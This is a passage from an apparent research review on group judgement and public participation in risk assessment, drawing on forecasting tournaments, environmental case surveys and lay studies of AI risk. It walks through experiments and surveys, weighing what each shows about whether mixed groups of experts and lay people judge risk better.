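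Researchers also disagree about why the random teams do well. Thompson built teams that were as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure, and these did worse than the typical random team, which suggested that randomness was responsible. Grim and colleagues instead measured diversity by how many of the available step lengths a team's members had between them. Teams that covered as many as possible beat the random ones. On this evidence, a team benefits when its members tackle the problem in different ways, and other differences may not help.

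*Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models of group problem solving give no reliable evidence of when it does. In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) still cite the result that diversity can beat ability as proof that diverse groups can be expected to outperform experts on hard enough problems, and use it to argue for diverse teams of AI agents.

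### What discussion adds

Neither the identity nor the simulation accounts for people changing one another's minds. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) tested the effect of discussion on an audience of 5,180 at a public event. People first answered eight general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, with 20 seconds for each. They then formed groups of five and had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of the eight. Finally, everyone answered all eight again alone.

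The researchers compared the group answers with the initial guesses, using the 280 groups that had complete data. One group's answer was no more accurate than the average of five people's initial guesses. But the average of three groups' answers was more accurate than the average of their members' 15 initial guesses. The average of four groups' answers had 49% less error than the average of all 1,400 people's initial guesses.

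Discussion also cut the average error in individuals' own answers by 31%. On questions the groups had not discussed, averaging people's second answers gave an error less than 3% lower than averaging their first, so answering a second time explains little of the improvement.

These results suggest that an organiser would do better running several small groups separately than relying on one. Group members' answers move closer together as they talk, so members can come to share a mistake. Navajas and colleagues found that averaging second answers from people who had all been in different groups gave an error 26% lower than averaging the answers of whole groups.

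The experiment tested members of the public on questions with known answers and included no experts for comparison. It shows that a few brief discussions can improve on many separate guesses, but not that adding lay people to a panel of specialists would improve the panel's estimates.

### Knowledge that only one member has

A mixed group's main advantage should be that its members know different things, but the group benefits only if they share what they know.

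*Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives a simple example. Three people are deciding whether a suspect is guilty. All three know the same two pieces of evidence against the suspect, and each also knows a different piece in the suspect's favour. Each person sees two reasons to convict and one to acquit, so all three would vote guilty. If they shared everything they knew, they would find three reasons to acquit and two to convict. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, because the best choice is visible only when the group pools its information.

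Groups are bad at pooling information that is split among their members. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* cites a review of 65 studies, in which groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the information was split up than when everyone had all of it. Larger groups tended to talk longer and spend more of the time on what everyone already knew, without necessarily deciding better. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, the experimenters gave members the same goals and paid them for good choices, but most groups still chose the worse option.

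People's tendency to talk mainly about information they share may explain part of the problem, but not all of it. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave each participant partial information about job candidates, then the record of a discussion that revealed all the information. Participants still hardly ever found the best candidate. The researchers attribute this to people judging new information by how well it fits the preference they already have.

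*Information Sharing and Team Performance*, a 2009 analysis by Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch of 72 studies covering 4,795 groups and about 17,000 people, found that groups that shared more information performed better. Members shared more when they cooperated, when the task had an answer they could show to be right, and when the discussion had some structure, such as an instruction to go through all the information before deciding. But groups whose members differed more from one another shared less, even though they had the most to gain from pooling their knowledge.

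The altered riverbank at Pickering was this kind of information. The modellers heard about it when they brought the group a specific problem with their data, and might never have heard about it if they had only asked whether people agreed with the model.

Competency groups have some advantages over the groups in these experiments, which typically bring strangers together for a single task. Members have about a year to learn what the others know, and at Pickering residents could also speak to the organiser in private. These practices plausibly bring out more information, but nobody appears to have compared competency groups with and without them.

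### Extreme conclusions and confident members

Discussion can also push a group towards an extreme. Navajas and colleagues found that opinions became more alike within each group but the groups moved further apart. Earlier psychologists had found a similar pattern, called group polarisation, in which a group's agreed position tends to be more extreme than its members' average position beforehand. For example, a panel that starts out mildly worried about an AI system might end up very worried without learning anything new about it.

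Small mixed groups do not always judge better than experts alone. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reviews research on group judgement, including a 2019 study in which social influence made people's estimates on politically charged questions more accurate and less polarised. In another study it reviews, small groups were more likely than large ones to reach the truth when members were biased, depending on how strong the bias was.

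Another danger is that members defer to whoever sounds most sure. Navajas and colleagues repeated their experiment in a laboratory with 100 people and asked how each group had reached its answers. "We shared arguments and reasoned together" scored highest, averaging 7.7 out of 10. Following the most confident speakers came next, at 6.0 to 6.9 depending on the question. In the main experiment, however, the groups' answers were more accurate than those produced by any of seven simple rules for combining the initial guesses. Some of those rules gave more weight to confident people, so the groups must have been doing more than deferring.

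Confidence is a good guide only if it reflects knowledge. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* describes experiments in which pairs of people made visual judgements. Pairs with similar ability did better than their stronger member did alone, but pairs with very different ability did worse. If partners treat each other as equals when they are not, the weaker one can make the pair's judgement worse than the stronger one's own.

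In a competency group, a hydrologist knows far more than a shopkeeper about flow equations, but may know far less about a particular stream. Scientists have titles and practice at public speaking, so residents may defer to them on questions where the residents know more. Giving everyone's opinion equal weight would not solve this. Members would have to work out who knows most about each question, which is easier if they ask one another how they know something and not only how sure they are.

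### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest test of whether different kinds of skilled people can agree about AI risk was a tournament held from June to October 2022, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. It brought together experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics with "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) counts 80 of the 169 participants as experts and 89 as superforecasters. Participants worked through four stages, and the organisers rewarded them both for accuracy and for written reasons that helped others forecast better.

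*The Extinction Tournament*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a tournament that was meant to produce better estimates by combining experts' knowledge with superforecasters' skill at prediction. Most of the disagreement between the two groups remained after months of discussion with money at stake. At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

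Three years later, the organisers could begin to check who had been right about more immediate questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions, out of 172, that had an answer by then. Both sides had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. These are the probabilities they had given to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
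|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. On climate technology, experts did worse because they expected faster progress. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. Participants' accuracy also had no clear connection with how likely they thought extinction was, so the results do not show whose long-term estimates of extinction risk to trust.

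The tournament also included a rare comparison with lay people. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant, roughly the difference between the middle of a class and the bottom 3%. This is strong evidence against giving a lay person's forecast of AI progress the same weight as a specialist's. The result doesn't measure the value of what residents contributed at Pickering, because the tournament's questions, such as the future price of hydrogen or how well an AI system will do on a mathematics test, didn't depend on local knowledge.

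Combining forecasts improved accuracy more than choosing between experts and superforecasters did. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. Individual forecasts were no more accurate than assuming nothing would change, though the median may have been slightly more accurate than that. Neither was more accurate than assuming existing trends would continue.

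In November 2025 the Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, in which 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy make forecasts roughly every month. Unlike a single tournament, the panel can show whether experts change their minds as events prove them right or wrong. But its members are specialists, like those in the 2026 Delphi study.

Experts may disagree about extinction risk partly because they have different ideas of what AI is. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI researchers and engineers and found that their beliefs fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a tool that people can control and switch off, and the other saw it as something that might develop drives of its own. The least worried tended to be the least familiar with ideas from AI safety research. Learning about those ideas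 might make people worry, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read about them. Only about a tenth of the people Field contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers came from one fellowship programme, so the survey is weak evidence of how common each view is. But it suggests that a panel made up only of experts could reach quite different conclusions depending on which experts the organiser invited.

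### Applying this to a group of a dozen

Most of this research did not put scientists and lay people in the same group. The simulations used algorithms, the audience experiment had no experts, and the tournament mixed two kinds of skilled forecaster. In hidden-profile experiments, researchers give members the facts, so no one contributes knowledge from long experience. The findings are therefore a better guide to running a mixed group than to whether it would outperform a panel of specialists.

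An organiser could collect members' views separately before the first discussion, asking each person to write down an estimate, the reasons for it and anything they know that others may not. This would preserve the differences that make averaging useful, and record unusual information before anyone has a preference to defend. The group could then go through every item before discussing what to conclude.

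The group could also split up for some questions, as the Pickering group did when it corrected the flood maps. A dozen people could form three groups of four, and each group could reach an answer before comparing it with the others. That is fewer than the four groups of five that clearly beat the large crowd, and a competency group's members would already have influenced one another in earlier meetings. Running four separate competency groups would better test whether a conclusion depends on who took part, but at Pickering's prices it would cost up to £440,000. Asking a few new panels to spend an afternoon on the most disputed estimate would be much cheaper.

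Making the group bigger is less promising. *The more the merrier?* finds that large groups may do worse on complex problems where it is hard to show that an answer is right. Each place matters more in a small group, so the organiser should ask what each candidate knows or can do that the others don't or can't. For the fraud tool, a caseworker, a claimant whose income varies from month to month and a statistician would probably notice different faults, while three statisticians might all miss the same one even if they differed in age and came from different towns.

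The choice of question also matters. Members could check claimants' files to find out whether the tool treats irregular income as a sign of fraud, and a resident who was right could show a doubtful scientist the evidence. Members have no comparable way to check a probability of human extinction, so a year of meetings might leave them as far apart as the forecasters were.

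## Does public participation lead to better decisions?

Experiments on group judgement mostly leave out the budgets, competing interests and officials who can ignore advice that are part of real decisions about risk. The largest body of evidence on real decisions comes from environmental policy. For decades, agencies have involved the public in choosing how to clean up waste sites or manage rivers and forests, and researchers have described more than 2,000 cases. On average, participants and researchers judged the decisions to be better in cases with more participation. There is much less evidence that the decisions were carried out or that they reduced harm.

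### Turning case studies into data

Case studies are hard to compare because each describes one decision in detail and its author chooses what to report. In a case survey, researchers answer the same questions about every study, using common scales. For example, if a study reports that residents near a landfill gave the agency well records it lacked, the researchers mark "yes" for added information. With enough cases recorded this way, they can look for statistical patterns.

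*The Quality of Stakeholder-Based Decisions* (Beierle, 2000) used this method to examine 239 American cases. The team screened more than 1,800 case studies and kept those that had enough detail, dated from 1970 or later and involved a government agency. They coded each case for over 100 attributes, usually as low, medium or high, and discarded any score that was little more than a guess. Pairs of researchers coded the same cases until they agreed two-thirds of the time, and then one person coded most of the rest. That level of agreement is normal for the method, but up to a third of the scores could depend on who read the case.

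### What counted as a good decision

In 1999, the Environmental Protection Agency's scientific advisers told the head of the agency they were concerned that bargaining among stakeholders would sacrifice good science to politics. To test this concern, Beierle scored the outcome of each case on up to eight criteria.

Four of them compared the decision with a likely alternative on cost-effectiveness, on whether it left some participants better off and none worse off, on whether participants or the case's author thought it was better, and on any other measure of quality the author mentioned. The other four covered whether participants had contributed new information, technical analysis, innovative ideas or a broader view of the problem.

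Of the 172 cases with enough information for an overall score, 117 (68%) scored high. The more intensive processes did best, both on outcomes and on the technical resources available to participants, meaning their own training and their access to experts:

| Type of process | Outcome scored high | Technical resources scored high |
|---|---|---|
| Public meetings and hearings | 53% | 39% |
| Advisory committees that did not seek consensus | 63% | 66% |
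| Advisory committees that sought consensus | 69% | 85% |
| Negotiation and mediation | 81% | 92% |

Two waste sites illustrate the difference. At the Lipari Landfill in New Jersey in the early 1980s, the Environmental Protection Agency mostly held public meetings with tightly controlled agendas. Residents had little technical help and contributed little to the clean-up decisions. At Fernald, Ohio, the Department of Energy set up a committee to agree on how to clean up a nuclear weapons plant. Some members had relevant expertise, and the committee also used outside consultants. After two years it settled on a plan that the department credited with saving taxpayers more than $2 billion.

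Beierle suggests that seeking consensus can itself improve decisions, because people who distrust one another check one another's evidence and ask for independent research. But consensus processes also tended to last longer, have more money and attract more committed participants, and the survey cannot separate the effects of these differences from the effect of seeking consensus.

The scores also need careful reading. Beierle based 72 of the 172 overall scores on a single criterion. Only 18 cases had evidence on cost-effectiveness, and half of those scored high. Fifty-eight cases had evidence on what participants contributed, and in 49 of those they had added information. Beierle assumed that some public input was better than none, so a case could score high because residents supplied useful data, even if the agency then made a poor decision.

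Few of the groups seem to have consisted entirely of lay people. In about 40% of the cases with data on this, most participants had substantial technical knowledge, and in another 45% some did. In the remaining 15%, participants had little obvious expertise. The negotiations, which scored highest, usually involved professional representatives who could commit their organisations to an agreement. A competency group excludes people acting in that role, so its organisers cannot assume it would do as well.

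### The National Research Council's review

The National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, reviewed the whole field for several federal agencies. Its report, *Public Participation in Environmental Assessment and Decision Making* (2008), concludes that participation improves the quality of agencies' environmental decisions and makes them more legitimate to those affected, if agencies do it properly.

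For public participation to improve decisions, an agency must have a "commitment to use the process to inform their actions", one condition quoted in FAS's *Public Participation in Environmental Decisionmaking*. Consulting the public only for show does damage in the long run. It also matters who has the power to define the questions, which is another reason to start a competency group before the scientists have settled on a method.

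*The Effects of Public Participation*, the evidence chapter of the National Academies review, evaluates processes by the quality of their decisions, their legitimacy, and how much they improve people's capacity to take part in future. It finds that more participation was associated with better results on average, but could also lead to worse results than a less participatory process would have. Specialists in dispute resolution, planning and environmental assessment had given similar advice for avoiding this, which was to involve the full range of affected people early and be ready to change course when new information appears.

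The National Academies found little sign that processes good at winning support were bad at getting the science right, as critics had feared. Beierle and a colleague, Jerry Cayford, had scored the 239 American cases on five kinds of result, including decision quality, trust in institutions and public education. Cases that did well on one tended to do well on the others, with a median correlation of 0.46 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Beierle and Cayford also warned that intensive processes sometimes reached consensus by leaving out people or issues, so a negotiation could look successful to its participants but fail more widely.

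The research most relevant to risk assessment concerned international reviews of problems such as climate change and ozone depletion. Scientists usually carry out these reviews alone to protect their credibility, but a 2006 study by Mitchell and colleagues found that the reviews influenced policy more when scientists and the intended users produced the knowledge together. According to the study, local knowledge also helped make the findings credible. However, the study mainly explained the reviews' influence, and an influential review may still be wrong.

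### What predicts a stronger plan

A team at Leuphana University in Germany later built a larger database, covering 307 decisions in 22 Western democracies. The team found more than 2,000 cases in four languages, identified 639 with enough detail to code, and took a random sample of those (Newig, Jager and colleagues, 2019, *Learning in participatory environmental governance*). Three people coded each case independently and recorded how confident they were in each score. The researchers then averaged the scores, weighted by confidence. They also included ordinary administrative decisions with little participation to compare with the highly participatory ones.

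To compare decisions as different as a forest plan and a factory permit, the coders estimated what would have happened under business as usual and scored that as 0. A decision close to the best achievable for the environment scored 4, and one close to the worst scored −4. The scale measures what the plan or permit required, not its later effect on the environment.

The team distinguished three features of participation: how intensively people communicated, how much power participants had over the decision, and how well they represented the interests at stake. Of these, only delegated power had a clear effect on the environmental score in the 2019 analysis, with a standardised coefficient of 0.21. Other things being equal, giving participants one standard deviation more power than average would be expected to raise a decision's environmental score 0.21 standard deviations above average. If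 the scores follow a bell curve, that would move a decision from the middle of the ranking to just above 58% of the others. Trust and a cooperative attitude had effects of about the same size. All the factors together accounted for roughly a third of the variation between decisions.

That model did not account for what the agency already wanted, which could create a misleading pattern. Suppose ten green-minded agencies always write plans that score 3, and ten others always write plans that score 1. If eight of the green-minded agencies share power with the public and only two of the others do, plans made with shared power will average 2.6 and the rest 1.4, even though sharing power had no effect on the scores.

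Jager, Challies and colleagues report in *Does Participatory Governance Benefit Environmental Outcomes?* that most of the links between participation and greener decisions largely disappeared once they controlled for the agency's goals. Agencies that favoured strong protection also tended to run more intensive participation. The effect of delegated power remained. In a fuller analysis of 305 cases, published in 2023, the team found that all three features of participation still mattered after controlling for the agency's goals, but delegated power was again the most stable predictor. Intensive communication predicted stronger measures for conservation but not for environmental health. The finding about power has therefore held across several versions of the analysis, while the findings about the other two features have depended on the method.

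### Why power might matter

Newig and colleagues tested whether participants with more power improve decisions by using their local knowledge. They measured how far people deliberated, how much they learned, and how far local knowledge and new ideas shaped the final decision. None of these had a significant effect on the environmental score once the analysis included the features of the process and its setting. But *Pathways to Implementation* (2020), which uses the same database and a different statistical method, finds that participation worked partly by building participants' skills and bringing their views closer together. It is therefore unclear from this database whether learning matters.

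A simpler explanation is that people use power to get what they want. *Participation improves environmental governance*, by Jager, Challies and colleagues, reported an early analysis of 250 cases. It found that good environmental results were associated with the representation of particular interests, such as conservation, but not with simply including more outsiders. Participants who wanted to exploit a resource had the opposite effect. The 2023 analysis also found that participants' environmental views strongly predicted the result.

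If this explanation is right, sharing power leads to stricter environmental protection when the participants favor it. Whether that is an improvement depends partly on one's values, because the scale always counts stricter protection as better. A farmer who loses grazing land to a nature reserve, for example, may reasonably disagree.

The most practical finding, from Newig and colleagues, is that local knowledge and new ideas were much more likely to reach the final decision when organisers used structured methods, such as professional facilitation and set procedures for collecting and combining what people knew. More communication without such methods made local knowledge and new ideas slightly less likely to reach the decision. This agrees with the experiments on hidden profiles, in which groups that simply talked often failed to use what their members knew. At Pickering, the maps and the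 bund model provided a structured way to include residents' memories in the analysis.

### From a plan to a result

Participants may agree on an excellent plan that nobody adopts. *From Participation to Policy-Making*, by Challies, Newig and colleagues on the Leuphana team, gives preliminary results on what became of participants' proposals. Politically binding decisions tended to be slightly weaker on the environment than the proposals behind them. Politicians were less likely to adopt recommendations when a project offered wide benefits but harmed its neighbours, as a waste plant might. They followed participants' proposals more closely when the process had done more to draw out what participants knew.

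Other evidence on implementation is mixed. Beierle cites an earlier study of planning around the Great Lakes that found no consistent link between good participation and implementation. Jager and colleagues found a stronger link between collaboration and action on the ground in North America than in Europe. *Can participation improve environmental governance?* (Newig, Kochskämper and colleagues, 2017) found that, in three water-planning cases, the most effective plans and implementation came from a well-run process in which stakeholders talked with officials and made voluntary commitments. Such commitments are useful where participants control the land or water, but claimants cannot make commitments on behalf of a welfare agency.

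Whether participation changes a decision also depends on who contributes. Maxam and Peti (2026), in *Evaluating the impact of public participation framing on decision outcomes*, studied environmental assessments of government plans. They found that a contribution's chance of changing the decision depended on whether it offered information, diagnosed a problem or proposed a solution, and on the power, legitimacy and urgency of the person or group making it. An organiser can therefore recruit people with little power and hear something valuable from them without the decision changing.

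Even a plan that an agency carries out in full may not reduce harm. The large case surveys contain very little evidence on this, since they mainly score decisions and what participants thought of them. Measuring the harm itself can take a long time. For example, years may pass before there is a flood severe enough to test a flood scheme.

### How reliable are the case studies?

Researchers may write up successes more often than failures, and people who helped to run a process may describe it generously. To check for both problems, Beierle's team identified 118 cases that an author had chosen to illustrate success or failure, or that someone closely involved in the process had written up. Of those with an outcome score, 73% scored high, compared with 68% of the cases with neither problem. The difference was not statistically significant.

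This is reassuring about the published cases, but it compares them only with one another, so it cannot detect failures that nobody published. Beierle argues that many of the cases came from dissertations that compared good and bad examples, and that few authors defined success as a high-quality decision. These points are sensible, but they do not show what the unpublished cases would look like. The National Academies add that reviewers who favour participation may be harder on studies that find it does not work.

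Participants who enjoyed a process, or felt that officials had listened, may rate its decision highly for that reason, which researchers call a halo effect. This could also produce some of the correlation between different kinds of success. The problem is probably smaller in the Leuphana database, because most case study authors judged the text of the agreement for themselves.

Comparing similar decisions within one organisation removes some of these difficulties. In a 2005 study, Laura Langbein compared eight Environmental Protection Agency regulations negotiated with stakeholders to six written in the usual way. The 152 participants rated the negotiated regulations better on 13 of 15 measures, including the quality of the scientific analysis. But opponents took the negotiated regulations to court just as often as the others.

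Another comparison, of 20 American estuaries in a participatory planning programme and 10 outside it, also had mixed results. Stakeholders in the programme reported more trust and fairness and thought their policies more effective, but scored lower on a measure of actual cooperation. The estuaries in the programme may have had harder problems to begin with, or people may have found it easier to change their attitudes than their behaviour.

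### What experiments add

None of these studies used random assignment to determine which decisions would involve the public. Random assignment matters because it would make the decisions with and without public involvement alike on average, including in what the agencies wanted. The National Academies found few randomized experiments on participation, and the ones they describe mostly measured people's opinions, not the quality of a decision.

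In one experiment, Joseph Arvai gave 378 people the same information about NASA's decision to use a nuclear generator on a space mission. He told some that experts had made the decision, and others that it was based equally on expertise and public participation. The second group supported the decision significantly more, although the two groups ranked the risks similarly. Since the decision was identical, participation could not have improved it. The experiment is good evidence that participation helps people accept a decision, and a reason to be careful with studies that judge the quality of a decision by asking people who took part.

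An experiment on planting trees to offset carbon emissions was a better test of reasoning. Researchers asked some people in an ordinary survey what they would pay for the trees, and asked others after a structured small-group discussion. Discussion led people to consider more issues and reduced the influence of their existing attitudes, but the average amount they would pay did not change. If they had been advising an agency on how much to spend, discussion would have improved their reasoning without changing the amount they recommended.

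The political scientist James Fishkin and colleagues have run larger exercises called deliberative polls, in which a random sample of the public reads balanced briefings, discusses an issue and questions experts. Some of the studies included a control group that did none of this. Participants learned facts and changed their opinions, and those who learned the most also changed their opinions the most. Social status did not predict who changed their mind. Opinions were as likely to move further apart as closer together, so an organiser cannot count on discussion to produce agreement.

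These experiments make it plausible that taking part improves people's understanding. To find out whether it improves decisions, researchers would have to randomly assign many similar decisions to be made with or without public participation. Agencies rarely have dozens of comparable rivers or waste sites awaiting a decision at the same time.

### What carries over to AI

Most of the evidence concerns particular places. More than 80% of Beierle's cases dealt with a single site or geographic feature. *Disentangling Puzzles of Spatial Scales and Participation in Environmental Governance* gives the usual argument for local participation, that people who live near a river or forest often know it better than the authorities do. A fraud tool in one welfare agency is fairly similar to these cases, but a general-purpose AI model with users all over the world has no equivalent of a local community.

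The decision-maker is often different too. Both case surveys covered public decisions, in which officials had a legal role and had to answer to elected politicians. A company deciding whether to release a model may have no duty to respond to the people it consults, and its competitors may not wait. The National Research Council's condition that organisers must commit to using the results seems at least as important here, but a company might not meet it. The environmental results do not show what would happen if a company delegated no power.

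The effect sizes do not carry over to AI, because they measure how green a plan was and AI has no single scale of that kind. Claimants with power over the fraud tool would probably ask for fewer false flags, while taxpayers might ask it to catch more fraud. Either group could move the decision towards its view, and a researcher would have to choose which change to call an improvement. The advice on structured discussion is safer to borrow, because it concerns how people pool what they know and depends less on the subject.

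AI may also be easier to study with a randomized trial. A welfare agency with forty local offices could choose twenty at random and let caseworkers and claimants there help decide how to use the fraud score. After a year, it could compare the two groups of offices on how many honest people had lost payments, how much fraud had gone undetected and what the process had cost. The trial would measure the harms directly, though twenty offices in each group might be too few to detect a small effect.

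## What have lay people added to the assessment of AI risks?

Research on lay people and AI risk is much newer than the research on rivers and waste sites, and most of it consists of surveys and short workshops. Researchers typically only asked people what worried them or had them examine a system for a few hours.

A study of lay participation might show that lay people found something new, that they agreed with specialists, or that someone changed an AI system because of what they said. Suppose a group of claimants examines a welfare agency's fraud tool. If they notice that it flags irregular income as suspicious, they have told the analysts something they didn't know. If they give a wrongly stopped payment the same severity rating as the analysts did, they have probably understood the task, but the assessment stays the same. In either case, the agency may keep using the tool unchanged.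 A panel that always agreed with experts would add little except reassurance, though researchers often present agreement as a success.

### Ranking risks

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes an early exercise with 1,000 Americans who matched the national population by age, gender, income and region. Over two weeks in June 2023, they used a website to say what they wanted to make sure of "when it comes to making AI safe for the public". The site showed them two statements at a time, and they chose the one they preferred or added their own. The organisers wrote 92 of the 136 statements in the final pool and participants wrote 44. Each statement's score depended on how often participants chose it.

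The top five statements all came from participants. This was probably not luck, since the chance of it would have been about 1 in 330 if it had made no difference who wrote a statement. Participants may have had concerns that the organisers had missed, but they may also have written broader statements. The fourth-placed statement was "That it is used to help (not hurt) people", which hardly anyone would vote against. The organisers' statements included more specific ones, such as that a language model should not pretend to be human. Participants also added their statements to the pool later, so these probably received fewer votes, which makes very high and very low scores more likely.

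The winning statement was that people should fully understand what AI systems are, and that "over reliance on something they don't understand is a huge concern". Experts in the 2026 Delphi study ranked over-reliance near the bottom of their list by severity. Participants in the two exercises answered different questions more than two years apart, so the results do not measure a disagreement, but they suggest that the public may emphasise a risk that specialists consider less severe than most.

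Six participants later discussed the results with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. One compared AI to satellite navigation, which has left people less able to remember routes, and said she could become dependent on ChatGPT in the same way. A developer who tests only the model would not see this effect, because it happens to the user over months. The organisers recommended that developers create tests for over-reliance. OpenAI had agreed in advance to consider the findings and, according to the Citizens Foundation's *AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), also sent the poll to some of its users.

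The organisers had hoped to learn which risks to build tests for, but statements about oversight, understanding and governance scored higher on average than those about any particular type of risk. Misuse scored highest among the specific risks. The question may have favoured safeguards over specific risks, since it asked how to make AI safe. The organisers also removed statements they could not act on, such as one saying that humankind should not be "dabbling in AI" at all. The ranking therefore cannot show how many people would have put stopping AI first.

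A survey four months later compared the views of 396 registered US voters with those of 118 researchers who had published at one of the three leading machine-learning conferences (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024, *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*). Both groups rated 18 risks, from loss of privacy to human extinction, on how likely each was in the next decade or two and how much damage it would do.

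The voters rated the risks as more likely and more damaging than the experts did, but the two groups ranked them similarly. Both thought the collapse of civilisation was much less likely than economic disruption or a loss of privacy, but much more harmful. The groups differed most on misuse, such as terrorists using AI weapons, which the voters rated as more likely and more damaging, relative to other risks, than the experts did. The voters also thought existential risks were more likely.

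Voters were more inclined to slow AI development, while experts were more inclined to maintain or speed up its pace. This fits the threshold rule for acting on uncertain evidence, under which someone who thinks a harm is more likely and more severe should accept more delay to avoid it. About 26% of voters wanted technology companies to manage the risks, compared with 15% of experts, so the voters were not simply more suspicious of the industry. More than half of each group preferred international bodies.

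The survey cannot show which group was closer to the truth. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that experts may play down risks they are helping to create, or that voters may overrate vivid dangers like terrorism. Asking about likelihood and damage separately at least shows whether two groups need to examine the causes of a harm, because they disagree about its likelihood, or its consequences, because they disagree about the damage.

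Only 120 of the 8,000 experts the researchers emailed agreed to take part, so those who did could have been unusually worried or relaxed. The voter sample needed heavy statistical weighting to match the electorate, which left it about as precise as a simple random sample of 140 people.

Both exercises are now mainly of historical interest. They took place within a year of ChatGPT's release, when most people had little experience of AI systems and the systems could do far less. Gruetzemacher and colleagues thought opinions had already shifted by the time they wrote up the results.

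### Foreseeing harms

Someone has to think of a risk before anyone can rank it, and people who know how a technology would fit into their own lives might think of different ones. Mun, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Particip-AI* with 295 Americans recruited from five ethnic categories and two age bands. The researchers described one imaginary system much like the chatbots of the time and another, five to ten years more advanced, with expert-level knowledge. Participants listed tasks these systems could do, and each chose one. They then described what would happen if people misused the system for that task, if it performed badly, and if nobody ever developed it, before deciding whether developers should build it.

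Among harms from misuse, participants most often mentioned social and psychological ones (35%), including manipulation, misinformation and damage to mental health. The harms they mentioned most often were not always the ones they considered worst. The table gives the share of participants who mentioned four other types of harm, and the average severity on an eight-point scale:

| Type of harm | Misuse: share | Misuse: severity | Poor performance: share | Poor performance: severity |
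|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 32.5% | 5.39 | 33.6% | 4.63 |
| Safety and security | 21.7% | 6.32 | 7.8% | 6.10 |
| Physical | 16.9% | 6.70 | 29.8% | 6.28 |
| Lost learning and skills | 12.9% | 4.41 | 12.5% | 4.42 |

Many of the risks that lay people have identified were already on experts' lists. Mun and colleagues found some that were not, such as a loss of trust in institutions. One participant expected that a faulty medical AI system would make people trust medical professionals less. An assessor who looked only at the system's errors could easily miss this, because the damage is to the doctors' reputation.

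Only about 6% of participants mentioned distrust of institutions, though, and the harm was new only compared with particular expert lists. The much larger catalogue behind the Delphi study might well include it. The researchers read about a quarter of the responses to create categories, then used GPT-4, an OpenAI model, to sort the rest. Its choices agreed moderately to very well with theirs, depending on the question. But this method would most easily have missed unusual worries that fitted none of the categories.

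The most useful part of the study may be its question about the harm of not developing a system, which an ordinary risk assessment might leave out. The harm participants expected from not building an application predicted their support for it better than the harms or benefits they expected from building it. For the fraud tool, the agency would have to ask how caseworkers would choose whom to investigate without a score, and whether honest claimants would be any better off.

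However, people's answers partly reflected their general view of AI. 83% of participants thought developers should build the application they had chosen. Among those who disagreed, 55% also thought that a system like the first one should not exist, compared with 14% of all participants. The organisers of the 2023 ranking had removed this kind of opinion from their pool.

Lay people can also suggest what to do about a harm. For *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI*, 40 people read short stories about how AI could harm the news media and its audiences within five years, from misinformation to job losses. They then wrote down who should act to prevent each harm, and how. The researchers combined similar answers into 228 proposals, involving 12 kinds of actor and 41 kinds of action. Another 86 people rated the proposals.

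The first group named the government most often, in 27% of the proposals, closely followed by technology companies and news publishers. But when the second group set priorities, the government accounted for only 10% of the proposals ranked in the top five for each harm, while schools accounted for 18%. Outright bans and strict limits tended to rank near the bottom.

One of the most popular proposals was that technology companies should get users' consent before training personalisation algorithms. It scored an average of 6.24 out of 7 for agreement but came up only once in the first survey. An organiser who had kept only the most frequent suggestions would have discarded it. The experiments on hidden profiles give a similar reason to go through every item before deciding.

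Participants also named groups that regulators may overlook, such as unions, which could insist on fair treatment when AI replaces workers. The EU's AI Act mostly places duties on the companies that develop or use AI systems. Some of the participants' other proposals were less practical. The proposal that publishers use more fact-checkers did not account for the cost, and letting governments punish false information could be dangerous if a government abused that power.

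The researchers did not recruit a representative sample, and they made important choices before and after the surveys. GPT-4 wrote the stories, each of which focused on a single harm. A policy expert on the team replaced three of the ten highest-scoring harms with others that seemed easier to regulate. The researchers also dropped suggestions that a government could not turn into policy, such as families encouraging one another to take time off from the news. This was reasonable for a study meant to inform policy-makers, but, as in the 2023 ranking, the final list includes only what the public proposed within limits set by someone else.

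### Auditing a system

In a participatory audit, people without technical training examine a real AI system rather than imagining how one might go wrong, as they must in a survey. They help decide what to test and judge the results. One of the largest such projects is PHAWM (Participatory Harm Auditing Workbenches and Methodologies), which the University of Glasgow leads with six other British universities. It started in May 2024 and aims to produce tools that let non-specialists run audits.

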